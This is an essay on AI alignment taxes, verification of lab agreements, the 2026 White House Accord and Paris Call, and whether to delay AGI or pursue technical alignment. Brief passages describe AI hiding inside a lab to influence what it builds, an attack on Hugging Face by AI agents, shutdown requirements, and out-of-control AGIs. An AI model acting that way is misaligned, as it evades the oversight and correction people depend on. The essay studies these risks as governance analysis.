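In the essay on tradeoff dials, Byrnes judged an alignment tax by its size, "the lower the better". Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that dials are inevitable but rejected this rule. Holtman argued that people who work on AI governance want dials that a law, or an agreement between governments, can force selfish developers to use, and not necessarily dials with a low tax. The most important thing is then that outsiders can detect and punish a developer that isn't using the dial as agreed. The size of the tax is secondary, because selfish developers will complain about any rule.

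Byrnes accepted that a dial is better if outsiders can check it, and added this to the essay. But Byrnes considers checkability separate from the size of the tax, and made the earlier comparison between taxes of 0.1% and 80% to show that both matter. Evading a tax can mean hiring lawyers, risking prison or moving to a lawless country, and hardly anyone would do that to escape a tiny tax. Byrnes also thinks complete enforcement would be especially hard for AGI research, which someone could do in a hidden basement or a secret military base.

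A simple condition connects the two positions. Let *t* be the share of its revenue that a lab saves by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that somebody catches it, and *F* the penalty as a share of revenue. A lab that cares only about money obeys the rule if

*t* < *p* × *F*

If the penalty is 10% of revenue and the chance of detection is 30%, the lab will pay any tax below 3% of revenue. If the chance of detection falls to 3%, it will still pay a tax of 0.1%. Even if detection is certain, it won't pay a tax of 80% unless the penalty is more than 80% of its revenue.

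Holtman is therefore right to emphasize detection for safety measures with a high tax, which selfish labs won't adopt unless someone is checking. But when nobody outside a lab can see a setting, *p* is close to zero, and no realistic penalty will enforce a high-tax choice. Byrnes is right to emphasize the tax in these cases, because the only remaining option is to make it small for the safe setting.

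Holtman replied that they probably didn't disagree fundamentally, but still found the tax framing too one-dimensional. The framing may also be bad politics. In British and American debates, Holtman observed, people who want to stop the government from doing something useful often call it a tax, while people who want it done call it enforcement. Holtman added that choosing how strictly to enforce also involves a tradeoff, since people may try to escape enforcement that is too restrictive.

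### What partial agreements make possible

Graded choices also have an advantage over a ban, because rivals can begin with a small step. Suppose two labs both want to wait twelve weeks before using a new model in their research, but neither trusts the other. A lab that waits the full twelve weeks alone loses twelve weeks to its rival. If the labs instead add one week at a time, and each continues only after the other has matched it, a cheated lab loses about one week. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling recommended dividing large promises into small ones for this reason.

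*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which a firm can lose little by slowing down first, even if its rival keeps racing. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader starts racing again without its lead, and its expected profits are only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. That loss is still enough to deter a leader that expects its rival to race, but a small subsidy or a modest chance that the rival will slow down too could change the decision.

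Partial agreements can also benefit the companies while harming everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under some conditions two firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. That arrangement would expose other people to more danger. A weak agreement could also make governments less willing to adopt a strong one. But labs that have admitted inspectors to check one modest rule will find it easier to add a second, because the inspectors are already there.

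### Checking a halt to training

A halt to training is in some ways easier to check than a graded choice. Training one of the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and a company can't easily hide those. Byrnes's hidden basement is a more realistic worry for small experiments. Outsiders can't see whether a company's staff read an agent's plans carefully or just clicked "approve". A halt is also at one extreme of the range of choices, so a single forbidden training run is enough to prove a breach.

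But negotiators would still face graded questions. Labs would keep using chips to serve customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. The agreement would have to specify how much labs could retrain existing models and how large their experiments could be. Labs would also be more tempted to cheat, since a lab that secretly trains a new model while everyone else has stopped gains far more than one that shortens its tests by a week.

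*Racing to Ruin* models a halt in which two firms can each continue or stop for good, and the risk grows as the technology advances. If they can watch each other perfectly, they always stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. If the delay is shorter, they always stop eventually, but they may go somewhat too far because each would rather stop second.

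Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other a lot, they almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm could stop immediately and hope its rival does the same, but faster detection reduces the downside of waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. An immediate stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Slightly better verification might therefore not help.

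Researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to check training. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep enough information about its training runs to show an inspector how each recorded model was produced. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored chips.

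Sampling makes such a scheme more practical. If a forbidden training run uses 1% of tracked chips, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding one that was used in the run. Sampling works much less well for a graded limit. Suppose a lab may use 10,000 chips for a training run and uses 10,500. Finding one of those chips doesn't prove a violation, because the lab was allowed to do some training, so the inspector would have to reconstruct the whole run. Records on chips also don't show many other graded choices, such as how well people supervise a finished model.

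These tools aren't ready to support an agreement between rivals. In July 2026, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for someone to develop tools for pacing. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". The Paris Call and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the other major agreement of that autumn, both rely mainly on people who evaluate or audit the companies. Neither provides for monitoring chips or training runs.

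### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, because Trump prefers that name. The Accord asks each company for what it calls "four layers of controls and audits", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

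1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after deployment. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
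4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord names several graded choices but doesn't set their levels. It requires monitoring without specifying how much, and it puts no limit on speed, which fits Gan's expectation that the Accord won't slow the race. Auditors must check whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but the company decides what it intends. A company that planned a week of light testing and did it properly could pass, while one that planned three months of thorough testing and finished only two could fail.

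Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Auditors also need standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is still a good one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework. The framework includes audits and comparable safety reports but doesn't mention the groundwork they depend on.

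Who learns the results may matter even more for an agreement between rivals. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to share their findings with competitors. Google can't learn from this process whether OpenAI has relaxed its tests, so it can't make its restraint depend on OpenAI's. Nvidia's signature could have helped, since its chips are an obvious place to keep records of training, but none of the four layers includes requirements for chips.

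The Accord also has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It does mention that the companies will meet regularly to update safety standards, and that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as done. The text could satisfy both partly because it leaves out the settings they disagree on.

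### The Paris Call

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The two agreements differ mainly in who sees the results of the checks:

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies monitor their models, with no minimum | Companies disclose capabilities and known risks, and support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
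| Shutting models down | Not among the four layers | Companies must have a way to do it, even during training and internal use |
| Speed of development | No limit | No limit |
| Who checks | An internal team and an outside auditor | Outside evaluators and national authorities |
| Who sees the results | A committee of the company's board | The public, except for sensitive findings |
| Penalties | None | None of its own |

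The requirement that a company be able to shut a model down is the closest either agreement comes to a rule that is easy to check. An inspector could ask the company to switch off a model and watch what happens. But the rule doesn't specify when the company has to shut a model down.

The signers also agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. These promises would make settings easier to see and compare, which would be necessary for an agreement on the settings themselves. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes a promise to give whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns. An employee may be able to reveal that a three-month test was a formality, which chip records would not show.

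The Paris Call leaves others to decide how strict safety standards should be. Companies promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise adds little in a country that has none. The wording is vaguest on open models, where a strict rule would affect signers most unequally. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards. Any strict rule against this would hurt those companies far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the declaration, developers "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models.

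Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the agreement sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories the day after the meeting, while Government.nl lists nine of each, including Japan and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both agreements. If they used the Paris Call to agree on longer tests, they would still be competing with three American labs that had promised only to audit whatever tests those labs chose to run.

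## Delaying AGI or solving alignment

People who want AGI to go well can work on agreements like the Accord and the Paris Call, hoping to delay AGI until someone knows how to make it safe. They can also do technical research that reduces what a careful lab has to give up. Which does more good depends on the alignment tax. The leading lab might well align an AGI without any agreement if doing so took only an extra month. If it took an extra ten years, no lab could do it alone, and research that halved the time would still leave a five-year delay.

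### When to reject a safety proposal

Byrnes would reject a safety proposal only if the safe AI could not match the unsafe one, however many extra resources it had, and was also too weak to do better safety research than people.

Suppose a lab trains an AI to imitate its best safety researchers. The AI will never have an idea that none of them could have had, so the alignment tax is infinite on any task that requires one. But the lab could run thousands of copies around the clock, and together they might do more safety research in a month than the researchers could do in years. The proposal could therefore still help solve alignment. The "STEM AI" on Hubinger's list is a harder case because it lacks knowledge of people. It could help with the mathematics of alignment, but it might be too weak for research on what people want.

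Byrnes's test doesn't account for time. A weak but safe AI is useful mainly as a research assistant for building a stronger safe one, and this works only if nobody builds a strong unsafe one in the meantime. If the assistant needs two years to find a better method and a careless rival needs six months to build an AGI, the proposal passes the test but still fails to prevent an unsafe AGI.

### A heavy tax on a small amount of work

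Even a very heavy tax needn't prevent a lab from using AI for safety research. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike supposes that each new generation of AI requires a fixed amount of alignment research, and that an unaligned AI could do it with computing power worth 1% of the new model's development cost. If the lab instead uses an aligned AI with a performance tax of 1,000%, the research takes eleven times as much computing power, but that is still only 11% of the new model's development cost. An AI that does alignment research also doesn't have to compete for customers, as a commercial model does.

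The result depends on the research costing little compared with the new model. If it cost 10% as much as the model before the tax, it would cost 110% as much afterwards. The tax on the next generation also mustn't be much higher than on the current one, or the taxes will compound. Leike doesn't work this through, but if each generation multiplied the research cost by another eleven, it would rise from 11% of a model's cost to 121% and then to 1,331%.

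Extra spending also can't always prevent delay. Eleven times as many chips will finish the research just as quickly if the lab can split it into many parallel experiments, but a one-month job might take eleven months if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Leike accepts that delay still matters here, because if alignment research falls behind, labs will have to slow down or pause, which would be "a very difficult coordination problem".

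Alternatively, researchers might find one solution that keeps working however capable AI becomes. The outcome then depends only on whether humanity can raise enough money to find it in time. If governments and companies could raise $100 billion and the search costs $10 billion even with the tax, a lower tax would save money without changing the outcome. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

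### A tax that changes as AI advances

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes both of Leike's possibilities with a single idea, the safety tax function. For each level of capability, it gives how much people must have spent on safety by then to avoid disaster, as a share of what they have spent on capability. Leike's ratio instead compares an aligned system with an unaligned one.

Some problems have lasting solutions. Fire-resistant materials can keep buildings from burning down, even buildings much larger than the inventors of those materials had in mind. Other problems, such as computer security, never go away, because each new kind of system gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture of the two. Security experts, for example, can fix a particular flaw for good, but others will appear.

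These invented figures compare the two extremes:

| Total spent on capability | Safety spending if there is a lasting solution | Tax | Safety spending if the problem is ongoing | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.05 billion | 5% | $0.2 billion | 20% |
| $10 billion | $8 billion | 80% | $2 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% | $20 billion | 20% |
| $1,000 billion | $10 billion | 1% | $200 billion | 20% |

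By the last row, the ongoing problem has taken twenty times as much money. It may still be easier for rival labs to handle, because no lab ever has to spend more than 20 cents on safety for each dollar it spends on capability. The problem that can be solved permanently has a peak safety tax of 80%, and a lab that refuses to pay it can get far ahead of one that does.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the safety tax's peak matters most for coordination. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to deal with, while one of 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. The next most important factor is probably how suddenly the tax rises. Suppose labs have spent $100 billion on capability and $10 billion on safety, and the next $10 billion of capability raises the safety spending they need to $60 billion. The tax at that point is only 55%, but $50 billion of their next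 $60 billion has to go to safety, so they would nearly stop working on capability for a while. A long peak is also harder to get through, since people may accept a burden for one year that they wouldn't accept for twenty.

The required spending also depends on how much risk people will tolerate. For a well-understood engineering problem, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% may take little more than some spare parts. Nobody knows how hard AI alignment is, so the same reduction in AI risk might take a bit more work or a hundred times as much.

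### Where the peak falls for AI

Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Early AGI, roughly as smart as people, would have few ways to cause a catastrophe that humanity couldn't recover from. It would struggle to build up power or run a secret research lab, which would need an enormous number of chips. It might hide inside an existing lab and influence what the lab builds, but staff can look for this. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, slightly weaker systems will probably have worked out most of the theory and practice of aligning it, so the tax should have fallen.

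The middle period is also when automated research is most likely to advance capabilities faster than safety. Capability research is probably easier to automate early because its results are easier to score. A program can check whether a new model solves more maths problems, but it can't easily check whether the model would act against its users' interests in a situation nobody has tested.

Suppose that while people do all the research, labs need 20 cents of safety research for each dollar of capability research, a safety tax of 20%. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the tax rises to 100%. If the speed-ups are reversed, it falls to 4%. Automating safety research is therefore one of the most valuable things technical researchers could do, as long as the automated researchers are safe. AI might also help rivals negotiate and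 check agreements, ideally before the peak.

Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture. It assumes that strongly superintelligent AI will have good judgement about questions that experiments can't settle, and one reader put the chance of AI having this philosophical competence by default at only 30% or 40%. If the reader is right, the tax may stay high for much longer. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents also shows that the tax isn't zero before the peak, although the attack did little damage, which fits Cotton-Barratt's view of early systems. Anthropic has now stated that it has met its threshold for automated research, so the tax may already be rising towards its peak.

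### The case for delay

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the need for delay with a simple model in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. To avoid disaster, the developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Three abilities make this possible. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation lets the developer locate the frontier and the range, and capability restraint lets the developer stop when further development would push the frontier outside the range.

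Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight for finding it. They also need the self-control to stop until they have melted the slime ahead. A better lamp lets them move faster, but they still have to wait while it works.

Suppose the frontier is at 50 on some scale of capability and rises by 10 points a year, while the safety range is at 60 and rises by 6. The frontier passes the safety range after two and a half years. To reach 100 safely, developers would have to wait for the range to reach it, 20 months later than the frontier otherwise would. If better research raised the range by 7 points a year, the delay would fall to about 9 months, and at 8 points there would be none. In this model, technical work shortens the delay needed for safety, but developers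 still have to hold back for as long as any delay remains.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that much technical safety research is worth little without restraint in development. A lot of this research involves testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for hidden goals or forecasting progress. Learning that a model is dangerous does little good if the lab releases it anyway. Other safeguards work only up to some level of capability, so someone must be able to stop development there.

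They also answer the objection that slower AI progress would slow safety research, because researchers need capable models to study and work with. If a race makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models before the next, more dangerous one replaces it.

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Suppose three generations of AI can do 1, 3 and 9 units of safety research a month. If each generation lasts six months, they do 78 units in total, and if each lasts a year, they do 156. Of the 78 extra units, 54 come from the third generation and only 6 from the first. A month of delay during the third generation produces as much safety research as nine months during the first, provided the third generation is still safe enough to use. This supports Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

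Alignment is also only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four other ways AGI could lead to catastrophe. Whoever controls an aligned AGI could use it to seize power. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Smaller disruptions could add up until society collapses. People could gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control. Preventing these will take laws, treaties and public debate, and a more capable model can't speed those up much.

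In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. A country that races may lose, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. They don't think China is yet determined to race, so the United States could start the race it fears by racing itself. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety on its own and with other countries.

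### Whether careful developers can protect everyone

Solving alignment would be less urgent for everyone else if the first careful developer could use its AGI to stop other people's AGIs. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that this would fail in many scenarios because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what defence requires, and the AGI may not have enough resources. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* gives the example of computer security, where a defender has to find every flaw but an attacker needs only one. Installing a fix also takes longer than exploiting the flaw.

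If Byrnes is right, a safe method protects the world only if everyone able to build AGI uses it. This makes the size of the tax more important, because people who don't care about safety will adopt a safe method only if the tax is close to zero or somebody forces them to. But the argument gives little support for relying on ordinary diplomacy, since Byrnes doubts that global coordination would solve the problem. The options Byrnes sees as feasible are extreme: someone could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, let friendly AGIs defend the world without humans being able to correct them, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a disaster. Byrnes thinks none of these is likely.

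Amodei is more hopeful, and expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. How well this defence works depends a lot on the kind of attack and the size of the lead. A lab whose AI finds software flaws six months before anyone else's can help fix many of them in that time. Six months would help much less against an engineered virus, because people would still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to billions of patients.

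### The case for relying on technical work

Amodei wants to slow AI down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits during the pause, and he believes companies can build it safely.

A halt is also hard to sustain. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, supports restraint but worries about algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. A secret project with few chips could therefore catch up with leaders who had stopped:

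| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Time to catch up, halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |
| 0.1% | 50 months | 80 months | 140 months |

Progress would probably slow during a halt because fewer people would work on AI, with fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold off for at least a few years the building of any AI that might end the world, but seriously doubts they could do so for decades. Checking that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms might require surveillance that was itself frightening.

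An agreement that allows AI to advance once it is safe is also harder to enforce between rival powers than within one country. Within a country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator that has no AI project of its own, but under an international agreement, an American lab would have to explain its methods to a body whose staff might pass them on to China. Countries could avoid this by sharing their methods openly, but the leader would then give up its advantage. They could also leave a single power in charge of enforcement, but Carlsmith fears that such a concentration of power could itself be a disaster.

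Delaying AGI also delays its benefits. Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that, for people alive today, even a well-run delay should last a few years at most, because many of them would die while waiting from things that a safe superintelligence might have cured. In his argument, the level of AI risk matters less than how fast it is falling. Even if AI is very likely to kill everyone, waiting another year helps people alive today only if it reduces that risk by more than their chance of dying that year.

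Bostrom puts that chance at 2.5%. Carlsmith prefers 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and thinks future generations should also count for a lot. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith uses a yearly risk of 0.1% from dangers other than AI. Suppose the first year of delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and each further year lowers it by half as much as the year before. As a rough guide, delay is then worthwhile for about this long:

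| Yearly risk from waiting | Worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 year |
| 0.75% | 3 years |
| 0.1% | 5 years |

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how much progress researchers make during it. If nobody did any safety research during a halt, the danger might not fall at all. Carlsmith objects to rules that would let AI advance only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, because the risk might stop falling long before anyone could meet such a standard.

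### How the two sides answer each other

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, doubts that technical work can succeed in the time available without international help, and thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. The project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, the project would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

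*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes the deal the project wants. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly. Larsen, who supports the plan, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan also addresses the complaint about lost benefits. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the slowdown still brings extraordinary economic growth, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. People would still wait longer for anything that only a superintelligence could provide.

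Other advocates want a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in capability but let people keep using today's safe AI. Some supporters of a halt respond to worries about secret projects by saying that countries could destroy many of the existing chips. In the table above, cutting a secret project's share of computing power from 1% to 0.1% adds 27 months at the usual rate of progress. That is valuable, but a halt of several decades would also require much slower progress in algorithms.

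MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in 2024 that people aren't currently smart enough to attempt technical alignment, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, which is probably longer than a halt to AGI development would last. If the halt ended first, there would be no enhanced researchers and no decade of ordinary alignment research to fall back on. Someone who is sure that only a ban lasting decades can save humanity has good reason to work only on getting one, but Carlsmith doesn't think anyone should be that sure.

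Carlsmith is just as critical of people who dismiss delay as unrealistic. If they admit that alignment might take longer than a race allows, their position for those cases amounts to "then our plan is to die". Political will can also change quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Governments that took the danger from AI as seriously as the Allies took the war could do far more than sign voluntary accords, though verification would still be difficult.

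Most of these people want both delay and technical work. Amodei and Lifland support waiting periods, and Lifland wants a pause partly to give researchers time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. They disagree mainly about how much delay is necessary, which depends on how high the peak safety tax is.

### Four cases

Suppose the most dangerous stage of AI development would take two years if labs spent nothing on safety. Labs have a fixed budget, so any money they spend on safety comes out of capability spending. If the safety tax stays at its peak for the whole stage, a low peak of 10% delays labs by about ten weeks, and a high peak of 400% by eight years.

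Suppose also that labs will accept a delay of five weeks when coordination is weak and two years when it is strong. A successful technical research programme halves the delay that safety requires, and a successful diplomatic programme doubles the delay that labs will accept.

| Case | Required delay | Accepted delay | Technical work only | Diplomacy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low peak, strong coordination | 10 weeks | 2 years | Safe | Safe | Safe |
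| Low peak, weak coordination | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| High peak, strong coordination | 8 years | 2 years | 2 years short | 4 years short | Safe |
| High peak, weak coordination | 8 years | 5 weeks | Nearly 4 years short | Nearly 8 years short | Nearly 4 years short |

With a low peak and strong coordination, labs would be safe without either programme. The main danger would then be that governments wait too long. If they imposed a ten-year halt when ten weeks would have been enough, hundreds of millions of people would die in that time, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. Technical research is still useful because it can show governments when to let development continue.

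Delaying AGI and solving alignment can replace each other when the peak is low and coordination is weak. Technical work has a practical advantage because researchers can start without anyone's permission. But labs may respond to safer methods by going faster, which could cancel some of the gain, and a common rule would prevent that. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would be about long enough.

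When the peak is high and coordination is strong, both programmes are needed. Without them, safety requires a delay of eight years, but labs will accept only two. Research cuts the required delay to four years, and diplomacy persuades labs to accept that long. The combined effect could be larger, because a longer delay also gives researchers more time with each generation of models. Gan's estimate that a common rule could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8% also depends on safety research continuing while the labs wait.

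With a high peak and weak coordination, doubling the accepted delay adds only five weeks, and halving the required delay still leaves it at four years. Technical work could still be enough if a breakthrough cut the required delay to a hundredth of its length. Otherwise, coordination has to become much stronger, perhaps through a frightening accident or research that convinces governments of the danger. Strong coordination would make the accepted delay twenty times longer, and the two programmes together would then be enough.
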